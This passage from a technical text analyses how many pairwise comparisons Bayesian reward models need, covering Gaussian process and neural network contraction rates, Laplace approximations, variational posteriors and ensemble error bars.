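Consistency doesn't say how many comparisons the analyst needs. For a Gaussian process, *Rates of contraction of posterior distributions based on Gaussian process priors* derives the rate from a single quantity, the concentration function. Its definition uses the reproducing kernel Hilbert space ℍ of the prior, which consists of the finite sums h = Σ cᵢk(uᵢ, ·) and their limits under the norm

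$$\|h\|_{\mathbb H}^2 = \sum_{i,j} c_i c_j\, k(u_i,u_j).$$

Functions in ℍ are typically smoother than draws from the prior. The concentration function at r₀ is

$$\psi_{r_0}(\epsilon) = \inf_{h \in \mathbb H:\ \|h-r_0\|_\infty < \epsilon} \|h\|_{\mathbb H}^2 \;-\; \log \Pi\big(\|r\|_\infty < \epsilon\big),$$

and the posterior contracts at any rate ε_n with ψ_{r₀}(ε_n) ≤ nε_n².

The second term measures how little prior mass lies within ε of the zero function, and it depends only on the prior. The first term bounds how much the log prior mass of the ε-ball around zero drops when its center moves to r₀. As with linear weights, moving a small ball from zero to h multiplies its prior mass by at least e^(−‖h‖²/2), where the norm is now that of ℍ. If r₀ is outside ℍ, the first term uses the function with the smallest norm among those in ℍ that lie within ε of r₀.

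Together, the terms bound the prior mass near the truth. For a Gaussian process, the same bound also implies the other two conditions of the rate theorem. The sieve contains every function within ε_n of some h in ℍ whose norm is at most M_n, where M_n² is a multiple of nε_n². Christer Borell's inequality shows that the prior mass outside this set is exponentially small.

For the entropy, take N functions in ℍ with norms at most M_n, all at least 2ε_n apart. The balls of radius ε_n around them are disjoint, and each has prior mass of at least e^(−M_n²/2) times that of the ball at zero. Their total mass cannot exceed 1, so

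$$\log N \le \tfrac12 M_n^2 - \log \Pi\big(\|r\|_\infty < \epsilon_n\big),$$

which is again at most a multiple of nε_n².

A Gaussian process with fixed hyperparameters therefore cannot fail the way the earlier prior with rough and smooth halves did. The argument does not automatically extend to priors on hyperparameters, because a mixture of Gaussian processes is generally not Gaussian. The paper extends it to a random overall scale with an upper bound, and notes that the rate deteriorates without that bound.

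The paper's classification theorem applies directly to comparisons because it allows any kind of covariate, including a comparison z. Under the logistic link, it doesn't require bounded rewards. The concentration function of g at radius 2ε in L2(Q) is at most that of r at radius ε in supremum norm, so bounding the concentration function of r gives a rate for the choice probabilities.

Brownian motion, a very rough random function of one variable, is a simple example. Its small-ball term grows like 1/ε², so the condition 1/ε² ≤ nε² gives a rate of n^(−1/4). A smoother true function doesn't improve this rate, because the small-ball term doesn't depend on the true function. Ignoring constants, reducing the error to 0.1 takes 10,000 observations.

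### Matching the prior to the truth

For several variables, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2011), in *Information Rates of Nonparametric Gaussian Process Methods*, calculate both terms for the Matérn kernel with smoothness α, whose draws have roughly α derivatives. The small-ball term is at most a multiple of ε^(−d/α). For a true function with β ≤ α derivatives, the first term is at most a multiple of ε^(−(2α+d−2β)/β). When β = α, both have order ε^(−d/α), and solving ε^(−d/α) = nε² gives

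$$\epsilon_n = n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}.$$

This is the best rate any method can achieve for functions with α derivatives.

Their own theorem covers numerical responses with normal noise, and it requires both α and β to exceed d/2 when the covariates are drawn at random. The two bounds involve only the prior and the true function, so they can also be combined with the classification theorem. That theorem does not need the d/2 restriction, because its conclusion is about choice probabilities, which are bounded, rather than the rewards themselves.

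A mismatched prior gives the slower rate n^(−min(α,β)/(2α+d)). Suppose the true reward has two derivatives in ten dimensions. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 takes 10⁷ comparisons with a matched prior, 10¹⁰ if the prior assumes five derivatives, and 10¹² if it assumes one. These rates are upper bounds on the error, but van der Vaart and van Zanten cite work by Castillo showing that they are typically tight.

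The squared exponential kernel is an extreme mismatch, because its draws have infinitely many derivatives. With a fixed length scale, it still gives consistency for every continuous function, because the prior puts mass near all of them, although Ghosal and Roy describe a prior on λ as necessary for consistency. But convergence can be slow. For a true function with β > d/2 derivatives, van der Vaart and van Zanten obtain the rate (1/log n)^(β/2−d/4), and they prove that the error shrinks only logarithmically for a large class of such functions. With one variable and β = 2, squaring the number of observations reduces this rate by only about 40%.

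Putting a prior on the length scale fixes this. The 2011 paper recommends the construction in *Adaptive Bayesian Estimation Using a Gaussian Random Field with Inverse Gamma Bandwidth* (van der Vaart and van Zanten, 2009), which stretches or compresses the process by a random factor whose dth power has a gamma distribution. The posterior then achieves the best rate for every β, up to logarithmic factors, even though the prior does not depend on β. The 2009 paper's settings include binary classification. In practice, analysts commonly pick the length scale that maximises the marginal likelihood instead of putting a prior on it, as Benavoli and Azzimonti describe.

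### The effect of dimension

Under the matched rate, an error of ε takes about ε^(−(2+d/α)) comparisons. With α = 2 and constants ignored, this gives:

| Dimension d | Comparisons for an error of 0.1 | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 300 | 5.7 times |
| 10 | 10⁷ | 128 times |
| 20 | 10¹² | 4,096 times |
| 100 | 10⁵² | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times |

Every two extra dimensions multiply the required data by ten. At the rate √(d/n), a linear reward with 100 features needs only about 10,000 comparisons for the same error. That rate depends on the strong assumption that the reward is linear. An analyst who assumes only that the reward has two derivatives has almost no prospect of learning it in 100 dimensions.

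No method does better than the Gaussian process over the whole class of functions with two derivatives, so reducing these numbers requires assuming a smaller class. One option is to assume more smoothness, since the exponent depends on the ratio d/α. In 100 dimensions, keeping the requirement at 10⁷ comparisons would take 20 derivatives. Another option is to assume that the reward has a simpler structure.

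### Compositional rewards

Suppose annotators judge each feature of a response separately, add up their judgements, and care less about further improvements once a response is good. The reward then has the form

$$r_0(u) = h\Big(\sum_{i=1}^d q_i(u_i)\Big),$$

where h and all the qᵢ are functions of one variable. Giordano, Ray and Schmidt-Hieber (2022), in *On the inability of Gaussian process regression to optimally learn compositional functions*, study functions of this form whose components are bounded and have slopes of at most 1. The best possible rate is n^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors, whatever the dimension. Properly calibrated deep Gaussian processes, which feed the output of one process into another, achieve it.

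An ordinary Gaussian process cannot. Giordano and colleagues prove that no mean-zero Gaussian process prior, whatever its kernel, contracts faster over this class than

$$n^{-(2+d)/(4+4d)}.$$

For d = 10 this is n^(−0.27), and it approaches n^(−1/4) as d grows. Reducing the error tenfold takes about 1,000 times as much data at the best rate and, for d = 10, at least 4,600 times as much at this one. For Gaussian processes built from wavelets, a family of localised basis functions, they prove a slower limit of n^(−1/(2+d)), which raises the factor to 10¹² for d = 10. They leave open whether this slower limit applies to every Gaussian process.

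One of their proofs reduces the problem to estimating a long list of unknown numbers, only one of which is nonzero. In regression with normal noise, the posterior mean of a Gaussian process is a linear function of the data, so the prior fixes in advance how much to shrink each estimate. Light shrinkage leaves noise in the estimates of all the zeros, while heavy shrinkage also suppresses the estimate of the nonzero number. A nonlinear method can base the shrinkage on the data and keep only the estimate that stands out.

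The result also affects error bars for the whole function. To cover the truth, the posterior must be much wider than a good method would need. Giordano and colleagues note that error bars for particular summaries of the function might still be efficient.

It is less clear how much this matters for reward learning. The theorem is for a continuous version of regression with normal noise, and its proof doesn't carry over directly to Bradley-Terry labels because the posterior mean is then no longer linear in the data. The constants are also tiny. In ten dimensions, the bound on the posterior mean starts to apply at about 958 million observations, where it guarantees only that the worst-case error is at least 0.00000002. Giordano and colleagues add that their result doesn't cover a Gaussian process on learned features, which is probably how an analyst would apply one to a language model. The comparison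 is still a reason to consider neural networks, which can exploit compositional structure.

### Designed features and text embeddings

An analyst might describe each response by three designed features, such as length, reading level and number of sources cited, and scale each to lie between 0 and 1 so that the covariates are bounded. The analyst also chooses the kernel and the priors on λ and τ, so the smoothness and growth conditions can be checked analytically. With a squared exponential kernel, the only condition on the true reward is that it be a continuous function of the three features.

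That last condition is an assumption about annotators, but data can expose some violations. The analyst can collect many comparisons for different pairs of texts that share the same two sets of feature values. If the choice rates vary between pairs by more than chance allows, the reward depends on something the features omit. The number of derivatives is harder to test, because a function can change sharply between the observed points.

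For text, all of these properties depend on the embedding. Dividing each embedding by its norm makes the covariates bounded, but it also merges texts whose embeddings differ only in norm. Assuming continuity rules out almost nothing, because there are only finitely many responses of up to 10,000 characters. If the embedding gives different texts different vectors, every reward function on these responses agrees with some continuous function of the embedding. The consistency theorem then applies, but it doesn't help predict how the posterior behaves at realistic sample sizes.

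The entropy bound depends on how steep the reward function has to be. Two medical answers, one recommending 5 mg of a drug and the other 50 mg, may have very similar embeddings but very different rewards. If the embeddings are 0.01 apart and the rewards differ by 3, the slope between them is 300. For functions with bounded slope in ten dimensions, raising the bound on the slope from 1 to 300 multiplies the entropy bound by 300¹⁰, or about 6 × 10²⁴. This factor is a constant in the contraction rate, and nobody can calculate it without knowing the true reward.

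If the embeddings lie near a curved surface of lower dimension, that dimension may determine the convergence rate, which would then be faster than the length of the embedding suggests. *Adaptive Bayesian Regression on Data with Low Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a Gaussian process with an ordinary kernel and a suitable data-dependent prior on its length scale achieves this rate even when the surface and its dimension are unknown. The theorem assumes numerical responses with normal noise. A version for comparisons seems likely to hold, because the main calculations concern the prior, but the paper does not prove one.

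The estimated intrinsic dimension of text embeddings is far below their nominal dimension. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) generated thousands of variations of biomedical texts with language models and embedded them in 768 dimensions. The estimated intrinsic dimension ranged from 10 to 21 for variations written by one model and from 4 to 32 for those written by another, depending on how random the generation was. These figures describe variations around individual texts. A real dataset covers many unrelated prompts, which adds regions to learn even if each has a low dimension.

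Estimates of intrinsic dimension also depend on the embedding model, as *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) warns, and even on the instruction given to that model, as *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) finds. If the reward function has two derivatives and constants are ignored, an error of 0.1 would require about 10⁴ comparisons when the intrinsic dimension is 4 and about 10¹⁸ when it is 32.

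## Neural network reward models

Reward models for language are neural networks, often with billions of weights. A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to them, most often the ReLU, max(0, t). Later layers build on features that earlier layers compute, which suits the compositional rewards that Gaussian processes learn slowly. A Bayesian neural network puts a prior on the weights, which implies a prior on reward functions.

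### A proof for sparse networks

Polson and Ročková (2018), in *Posterior Concentration for Sparse Deep Learning*, verify the three conditions for deep ReLU networks in regression with normal noise. The input has d features between 0 and 1, and the true function has β derivatives, with β < d. Every network has L layers of width W = 12dN, where L grows like log n. The prior has four parts:

- The width multiplier N has a Poisson distribution restricted to positive values.
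- The number s of nonzero weights has probability proportional to e^(−λs).
- All ways of placing the s nonzero weights in the network are equally likely.
- Each nonzero weight is uniform between −1 and 1.

Statisticians call this a spike-and-slab prior because it combines a spike of probability at zero with a continuous distribution, the slab. The sieve consists of the networks with N ≤ N_n and s ≤ s_n.

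**Entropy.** Two networks with the same nonzero positions and nearly equal weights have nearly equal outputs. But each layer can multiply an error in an earlier weight by roughly its width, so the weights must agree to within about ε/W^L. Counting positions and values gives an entropy in supremum norm of at most

$$(s+1)\,\log\Big(\frac{2}{\epsilon}\,(L+1)\,(W+1)^{2(L+2)}\Big).$$

Both L and log W are of order log n, so each nonzero weight adds about log² n.

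The prior on s has an exponential tail, so s_n must be a large enough multiple of nε_n² to keep the prior mass outside the sieve small. The Poisson tail of N falls faster.

An approximation theorem by Johannes Schmidt-Hieber gives a network with about N log n nonzero weights that approximates the truth with an error of order N^(−β/d). The prior mass near the truth is at least the probability of drawing the right N and s, the right positions for the nonzero weights, and weight values close to those of the approximating network. Each nonzero weight again adds at most order log² n to the negative logarithm of this probability.

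An error of ε therefore requires N of order ε^(−d/β). Ignoring logarithms, solving ε^(−d/β) = nε² gives the rate n^(−β/(2β+d)). A Gaussian process achieves the same rate if its smoothness matches β, but this prior doesn't depend on β. The posterior probability of using more than s_n nonzero weights also tends to zero.

The published entropy calculation for this prior omits a factor of log² n. The sieve allows s to be of order nε_n², and each weight adds a term of order log² n to the entropy, so the total entropy is of order nε_n² log² n. The theorem still holds, but with a slightly slower rate. Under Castillo's version, which has a separate sequence for entropy, the posterior contracts at the original rate multiplied by log n. *Posterior Contraction for Sparse Neural Networks in Besov Spaces with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lee, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids the extra factor by using a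 steeper prior on s, proportional to e^(−λs log² s).

Polson and Ročková's argument also applies to comparisons, though they don't treat them. Their bounds on entropy and prior mass hold in supremum norm for the network r, and the earlier conversion gives bounds for the reward difference g. The posterior for the choice probabilities then contracts at the same rate for any comparison distribution Q.

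The rate omits very large constants. For ten features and β = 2, the approximation theorem requires N to be at least 3¹⁰ = 59,049, or about seven million units per layer. With a million observations, its bound on that network's approximation error is more than 10,000, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a dataset of this size.

### Fully connected networks with ordinary priors

Sampling from a spike-and-slab posterior is slow because the algorithm has to search over patterns of zero weights. In practice, the most common prior gives every weight an independent normal distribution. Kong and Kim (2024) prove the first near-optimal contraction rate for such priors in their paper *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors on the weights*.

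The difficulty was showing that the prior puts enough mass near the truth. Known approximating networks had either mostly zero weights or weights that grew without limit as the approximation improved. A normal density at a weight of size B is proportional to e^(−B²/2), so a normal prior gives very little probability to networks with large weights. Kong and Kim construct fully connected networks whose weights stay below a fixed bound. For any large M, their network has depth of order log M, width of order M^d and error of order M^(−2β).

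The prior then needs only a density of at least δ^T on every bounded box of weights, where T is the number of weights and δ > 0 may depend on the box but not on T. Independent normal and Laplace priors satisfy this, as do many hierarchical ones. The condition doesn't restrict the prior's tails. It doesn't need to, because for a given n the architecture is fixed and the output is truncated to between −F and F, and such a class has limited entropy in an average norm however large its weights are. Lee and colleagues mention a standard tool for proving this, the VC dimension, which measures how many different labellings a class can produce.

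Kong and Kim also cover logistic regression, so their theorem applies directly to comparison labels. The posterior for the choice probabilities contracts at n^(−β/(2β+d)), up to logarithmic factors. However, entering both responses as a single input doubles d, as it does for a Gaussian process. Applying the same reward network to each response and subtracting the outputs avoids the doubling, because the entropy and prior-mass bounds carry over to the difference.

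Neural networks have an advantage over Gaussian processes when the reward is a composition of simple functions. Kong and Kim obtain the rate n^(−β'/(2β'+d')), where β' is the number of derivatives and d' the number of inputs of the hardest component. In the earlier example of annotators who add up judgements of separate features, the rate is n^(−1/3) in any dimension, which no Gaussian process with mean zero achieves in regression.

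Lee and colleagues consider rewards that vary more smoothly in some directions than in others. They use Besov spaces, which measure smoothness on average and so can include functions with jumps. If the reward has smoothness s_j in feature j, the rate is

$$n^{-\tilde s/(2\tilde s+1)}, \qquad \frac{1}{\tilde s} = \sum_{j=1}^d \frac{1}{s_j},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Suppose two of ten features have smoothness 1 and the other eight have smoothness 8. The sum is 3, and an error of 0.1 takes about 100,000 observations. If all ten had smoothness 1, it would take about 10¹². The result concerns the ordinary posterior under sparse or strongly shrinking priors, and it extends to binary labels with a logistic link. For simplicity, Lee and colleagues assume that the true log-odds lie between −1 and 1, which limits choice probabilities to between 27% and 73%.

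### Heavy-tailed weights

Castillo and Egels (2024), in *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights*, get the effect of sparsity without exact zeros. Each weight is σ times an independent draw from a heavy-tailed distribution such as the Cauchy, and the scale σ is

$$\sigma = \exp\big(-(\log n)^{2(1+\delta)}\big)$$

for some small δ > 0. With a million observations, σ is less than 10⁻⁸², so almost all weights are negligible. But a Cauchy weight still exceeds 1 with probability of about σ. For δ close to zero, each weight of ordinary size therefore adds only about 191 to the negative log prior probability. If the draws were normal, it would add more than 10¹⁶⁵.

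Castillo and Egels use a network of width √n and depth slightly greater than log n, which has more than 13 million weights for a million observations. They don't need to control the entropy of this large class of networks because they use a fractional posterior. It contracts at a near-optimal rate for compositional functions, even when their smoothness and structure are unknown. With a wider network, it also adapts to inputs that lie near a low-dimensional surface, as text embeddings may.

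### A prior that does not change with n

In all these theorems, some part of the prior depends on the number of observations, n. Polson and Ročková increase the depth with n, Kong and Kim also increase the width, and Castillo and Egels shrink the scale of the weights as well. An analyst who collects more comparisons would have to replace the prior rather than update the old posterior.

Nguyen, Westerhout and Arbel (2026), in *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction*, remove this dependence for networks with one hidden layer. Their prior first draws the width k from a fixed distribution and then draws the weights. The width distribution must satisfy

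$$\log \pi(k) \ge -C\,k\log(ek)$$

for some constant C, so that widths large enough for a good approximation are not too improbable. The weights can have Student t distributions that do not depend on k. They can also be normal, provided the variance of the output weights grows like k^(3/d), because good approximations may need large output weights. In regression with normal noise, the fractional posterior contracts at (log n/n)^(β/(2β+d)) for every β up to 1.

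The width condition allows probabilities proportional to 1/k². In the earlier example with rough and smooth halves, weights of that form on the number of cells helped rough functions dominate the ordinary posterior. A fractional posterior prevents this, and Nguyen and colleagues say a result for the ordinary posterior would need additional control of inaccurate networks, including very large ones. They don't show that the ordinary posterior fails under their prior, so whether it does remains open.

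In regression, they also truncate the posterior draws at a level estimated from the data. Without truncation, a draw could take enormous values on a few rare inputs and have a large squared error. Comparisons don't require truncation for conclusions about choice probabilities, which are already bounded. The general theorem for fractional posteriors bounds a Rényi divergence, which is related to the KL divergence and controls squared Hellinger distance up to a constant. Nguyen and colleagues establish enough prior mass in the supremum norm to apply this theorem to Bradley-Terry labels.

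Nguyen and colleagues ran simulations with one input variable and up to 4,096 observations. Between 2,048 and 4,096 observations, the mean squared error for a function with β = 1 fell as n^(−0.71), close to the theoretical rate of n^(−0.67). But in the example fits they plot, none of the 95% posterior intervals contained the true value at the function's central minimum. They give no coverage guarantee for these intervals.

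### Guarantees for maximum likelihood

Developers usually fit one reward network by maximum likelihood instead of computing a posterior. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) bound the error of that fit in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*. They assume a bounded reward with β derivatives and the same finite set A of responses for every prompt. The comparisons must also connect all the responses. To measure this, they form a matrix from the share of comparisons that each pair receives and require its smallest nonzero eigenvalue to stay above a constant κ.

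With high probability, the squared error of the fitted reward is then at most of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{|A|}}{\kappa}\, N^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$$

after N comparisons, up to logarithmic factors and other constants. The error itself is the square root of this, so the rate is slower than the contraction rates above. With β = 2 and ten features, an error of 0.1 takes about 10¹⁴ comparisons instead of 10⁷. The difference comes from the proof. Luo and colleagues bound the largest gap between the average and expected log-likelihood over the entire network class, and this gap generally shrinks no faster than 1/√N. The contraction proofs exploit the fact that networks close to the truth also have log-likelihoods close to the truth's.

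The bound grows faster with the number of responses than its factor √|A| alone, because κ also depends on |A|. The eigenvalues of the matrix sum to 2 and one of them is zero, so κ is less than 2/(|A| − 1). The bound therefore grows at least as fast as |A|^(3/2), which makes it unsuitable for free text, where almost every response is new.

Luo and colleagues also bound the regret from choosing the response with the highest fitted reward. They assume a margin condition, under which close calls are rare. For some a between 0 and 1, the share of prompts on which the best response beats a given alternative with probability at most ½ + t is at most a constant multiple of t^(a/(1−a)). If Δ² is the squared error of the reward, the regret is at most a constant multiple of (Δ²)^(1/(3−2a)). The exponent rises from about 1/3 when a is near 0 to about 1 when a is near 1, where annotators clearly prefer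 one response on almost every prompt.

A simple argument improves on this bound when a is small. If the fitted reward ranks a worse response first, the loss on that prompt is at most the sum of the errors on the chosen response and the best one. Averaging over prompts gives a regret of at most √2 Δ, or an exponent of 1/2, with no margin condition. Treating prompts with small and large gaps separately raises the exponent to 1/(2−a), which is larger than 1/(3−2a) for every a below 1.

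The network in their theorem is also far larger than networks used in practice. For ten features, β = 2 and a million comparisons, it would have about 290,000 layers, each about a million units wide. Their experiments used 16,384 comparisons, ten features and networks with 3 to 13 layers. Regret was close to its minimum over a broad range of sizes and rose only for the largest networks. Ordinary networks can evidently learn such rewards, so the prescribed size comes from the approximation theorem rather than a practical need.

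### Seven billion weights

Suppose a reward model has 7 billion weights and is fitted to a million comparisons. Squared Hellinger distance never exceeds 2, so nε_n² is at most 2 million for any informative radius. An entropy bound that adds 1 for each weight is therefore at least 3,500 times too large.

Actual bounds add much more. A fully connected ReLU network with 32 layers of about 15,000 units has roughly 7 billion weights. If every weight lies between −1 and 1, the covering bound that Lee and colleagues use adds about 620 per weight to the metric entropy at a radius of 0.1, or more than 4 trillion in total.

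These figures make the bound useless, but the true entropy may still be small. No two choice models are as far apart as √2 in Hellinger distance, so at that radius the packing number is 1 and the true entropy is zero. The bound is still in the trillions there because it counts settings of the weights rather than differences in choice probabilities.

We can get a much smaller bound than the one based on weights by ignoring the network. On a fixed list of a million comparisons, any choice model is a list of a million probabilities. Eight intervals cover all possible probabilities to within a Hellinger distance of 0.1. So 8^1,000,000 balls are enough to cover every choice model on the list, which gives an entropy bound of about 2.1 million, while the bound based on weights is two million times larger.

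Symmetry explains very little of this excess. Reordering the units within a layer doesn't change the function, but the logarithm of the number of orderings is only about 4 million. Most of the excess comes from allowing for the worst possible amplification of errors through the layers, and from counting weight changes that barely affect any choice probability.

Even 2.1 million is too large for a useful guarantee. As in the 512-feature example, the theorem rules something out only if the radius 6.3ε_n is below 0.77, so ε_n must be below about 0.12. At that value, nε_n² is about 15,000, which the earlier calculation gives as the entropy of a linear reward on roughly 1,600 features.

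A usable bound for the large network would require counting distinguishable choice probabilities under Q, only within a region that holds almost all the prior mass. That region would need an entropy of at most 15,000, and the prior would also have to put at least e^(−15,000) of its mass near the truth. Zhan and colleagues' confidence sets for maximum likelihood require a similar count, so the problem remains even without a prior. Training only a small linear layer on frozen features would limit the entropy, but the true reward would then have to be linear in those features.

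### Pretraining as an unstated prior

A reward model starts from the weights of a pretrained language model, which makes some reward functions much easier to reach than others. Pretraining therefore acts like a prior, although the reward functions that training can reach also depend on the learning rate, the number of steps and which layers stay frozen. Developers don't write down a prior distribution over reward functions, and the theorem's prior-mass condition can't be checked until someone does.

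One candidate is a normal prior centered on the pretrained weights. It may depend on the pretraining data, but not on the comparisons. If the pretraining text contained some of the same labels, the posterior would count them twice. Kong and Kim allow any normal prior whose mean vector has entries that stay within a fixed bound and whose covariance matrix has eigenvalues that stay between two positive constants. They mention transfer learning as a use for such priors.

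However, their rate is the same whether the means come from a pretrained model or from a random number generator. Any benefit from pretraining lies in the constants. To see how large it would have to be, suppose a good reward network differs from the pretrained one by 1% of a prior standard deviation in each of 7 billion weights. Moving a small ball from the center of the prior to this network can then multiply its prior mass by as little as

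$$\exp\big(-\tfrac12 \times 7\times10^9 \times 0.01^2\big) = e^{-350{,}000}.$$

To keep this exponent within 15,000, the typical difference would have to be about 0.2% of a standard deviation. A narrower prior around the pretrained weights reduces the entropy but makes this requirement harder to meet. Other weight settings may produce nearly the same reward function, so the true prior mass could be much larger than this bound. Nobody has a way to calculate that mass for a real reward model.

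The theorems for deep networks also make the architecture grow with the number of comparisons, n, while developers choose a model based on its general ability and their budget, then collect comparisons. If the architecture stays fixed as n grows, the problem has finitely many parameters, and consistency requires that some setting of the weights reproduce the true choice probabilities. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the classical parametric limit would describe a dataset with far more than 7 billion comparisons. Lee and colleagues leave transformers, the architecture behind language models, to future work.

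The smoothness β of human preferences is also unknown. Adaptive priors achieve the appropriate rate even when β is not specified, but the analyst still can't tell what that rate is. Ignoring constants, a reward model with ten features needs about 30,000 comparisons to reach an error of 0.1 if the reward has four derivatives (β = 4), and about 10²² if β = ½.

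## The error bars computed in practice: Laplace approximations and ensembles

The contraction theorems for neural networks concern exact posteriors, but nobody can compute one over the weights of a large reward model, so developers who want error bars compute a substitute. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, describes ensembles of several fitted models as the most common choice and Laplace approximations as the main Bayesian alternative. Some developers instead fit a variational posterior, which is the member of a convenient family of distributions closest to the exact posterior in KL divergence.

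Contraction of the exact posterior can carry over to a substitute V. Let A be a set of reward functions far from the truth. In a proof about neural networks, Jantre, Bhattacharya and Maiti (2021), in *Layer Adaptive Node Selection in Bayesian Neural Networks*, derive an inequality that amounts to

$$V(A) \le \frac{K(V;\Pi) + \log 2}{\log\big(1/\Pi(A \mid \text{data})\big)},$$

where K(V; Π) is the KL divergence from V to the exact posterior. If the exact posterior gives A a probability of e^(−100) and the divergence is 5, V gives A at most 5.7%. In the proof of the contraction theorem, the exact posterior probability of distant functions is at most of order e^(−2nε_n²). V therefore contracts at the same rate if its divergence grows more slowly than nε_n². An approximation can be quite inaccurate and still meet this requirement.

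### A Gaussian on the last layer

A Laplace approximation replaces the log posterior with its second-order Taylor expansion at the peak, which gives a normal distribution. For a linear reward head with fitted weights θ̂ and a prior with precision λ (the inverse of its variance), the approximation is

$$\theta \mid \text{data} \approx N\big(\hat\theta,\ H^{-1}\big), \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma(\hat g_i)\big(1-\sigma(\hat g_i)\big)\,\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top,$$

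where Δᵢ is the feature difference of comparison i and ĝᵢ its fitted reward difference. If the features stay fixed, their number does not grow, the comparisons span them and the true reward is linear in them, the normal limit described earlier makes this approximation accurate, and contraction carries over.

The argument no longer applies when the same comparisons also train the layers that compute the features. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, train about 6 million weights but compute the Hessian for only the 512 or so in the final layer, so their Gaussian treats the learned features as known. A consistency proof would have to show that training leads to features in which the true reward is linear. The error bars would be right only if the remaining error in the features were also small compared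 with the spread of the Gaussian over the final layer's weights.

*RewardUQ* fixes the features but drops the factors σ(ĝ)(1 − σ(ĝ)) from the Hessian H, so that an active-learning system can update H with little computation. These factors are at most ¼, so wherever the data outweigh the prior, the standard deviations are at most half of what the Laplace formula gives.

The formula for the centre is also a problem. *RewardUQ* minimises the average loss plus (λ/2)‖θ‖², whereas a fixed prior would add this penalty to the total loss. If λ stays fixed, the penalty's influence does not fade as data accumulate, and the fitted weights converge to the wrong values. For example, with one feature that differs by 1 in every comparison, a true weight of 1, and λ = 0.01 (a value included in the paper's search), the fitted weight tends to 0.952. With 62,000 comparisons the stated standard deviation is 0.004,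 so the true weight is 12 standard deviations from the fitted one. Shrinking λ in proportion to 1/n would fix this.

### Variational posteriors

Variational posteriors have the most complete theory. Zhang and Gao (2017), in *Convergence Rates of Variational Posterior Distributions*, prove that they contract under nearly the same conditions as exact posteriors, with a squared rate of

$$\epsilon_n^2 + \gamma_n^2, \qquad \gamma_n^2 = \frac1n \inf_{V \in \mathcal{S}} \mathbb{E}\,K\big(V;\Pi(\cdot \mid \text{data})\big),$$

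where 𝒮 is the variational family and the expectation is over data from the truth. The testing and sieve conditions must hold at every radius above ε_n. The prior-mass condition uses a Rényi divergence of order above 1, which is stricter than the KL divergence. For Bradley-Terry labels this costs little. If two reward differences are within ε of each other in supremum norm, their Rényi divergence of order 2 is at most (e^ε − 1)², so the earlier supremum-norm bounds on prior mass still work.

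The remaining task is to bound γ_n. Zhang and Gao show that for any V in the family,

$$n\gamma_n^2 \le K(V;\Pi_{\text{prior}}) + n\int K(p_0;p_\theta)\,dV(\theta).$$

We therefore need only find one member of the family that concentrates near the truth without moving too far from the prior. The most common family, called mean-field, makes all weights independent. If the prior does too, restricting it to a small box around good weights gives another product of independent distributions, whose divergence from the prior is the negative logarithm of the box's prior mass. The condition on the approximation thus becomes another prior-mass condition. For a linear reward on d fixed features, this divergence grows like d log n, so the mean-field posterior contracts at √(d log n / n), the same rate that the first calculation gave for the exact posterior.

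Jantre and colleagues make a similar argument for regression with normal noise, using networks whose prior can switch off whole units. They need only the usual conditions and the bound on the two terms above. In their example, the rate is n^(−ϱ) log³ n, where ϱ depends on the smoothness of the true function. With a million observations, log³ n is about 2,600, so even for ϱ = 1/3 the bound is about 26, which exceeds the largest possible Hellinger distance.

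Zhang and Gao stress that their rate is an upper bound, and that a variational posterior can even contract faster than the exact one. But a variational posterior can have a good rate and still have the wrong spread. Suppose the weights on length in words and length in sentences have a posterior correlation of 0.95. The best mean-field approximation then gives each weight only 31% of its correct standard deviation, and a 95% interval that would otherwise be accurate covers the truth 46% of the time, however large n is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the approximation and the exact posterior is 1.16 at every sample size, so it adds only 1.16/n to the squared rate.

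This theory does not cover the variational reward model that Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) propose in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. Each response activates a set of non-negative factors, and the reward is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by a shared factor weight. They fit the underlying language model by maximisation, without a prior, so the whole reward function has no exact posterior to approximate.

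They also multiply the KL terms in their objective by 0.00001, a value tuned for accuracy, instead of the standard 1. In the objective as written, this is equivalent to counting every label 100,000 times. But their algorithm averages the likelihood over comparisons, which brings the weight for the shared factors close to its standard value of 1/n. The penalty on the activations of individual responses is still far too weak for their spread to approximate a posterior.

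### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of reward models fitted from different random starting points, and developers use the standard deviation of their scores as an error bar. *RewardUQ* tests an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model, and another of 8 sets of low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the weights throughout the model. It also tests dropout, a related method that scores each response 20 times with one model, randomly disabling part of the final embedding each time.

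The results on variational posteriors do not apply to ensembles. An ensemble puts all its probability on a few points. A continuous posterior gives those points probability zero, so the KL divergence between them is infinite. To prove consistency, it would be enough to show that every member converges to the truth. The bound of Luo and colleagues comes close to showing this, but it assumes training finds the exact maximum of the likelihood.

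Even if every member converges, the spread between members can be wrong. *RewardUQ* includes a penalty that pulls each small network towards its random starting weights, to keep the networks diverse. To see what such a penalty does, suppose we estimate a number θ from n measurements with variance 1, under a standard normal prior. Each member draws its own θ_k from the prior and minimises

$$\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i-\theta)^2 + \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^2.$$

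The solution is (Σxᵢ + θ_k)/(n + 1). The members' standard deviation is therefore 1/(n + 1), whereas the exact posterior's is 1/√(n + 1). After 10,000 measurements, every member is accurate to about 0.01, but the ensemble's spread is 0.0001, and its 95% interval contains the true value less than 2% of the time. Giving each member its own resampled dataset, as some earlier reward ensembles did, restores a spread of about 1/√n in this example.

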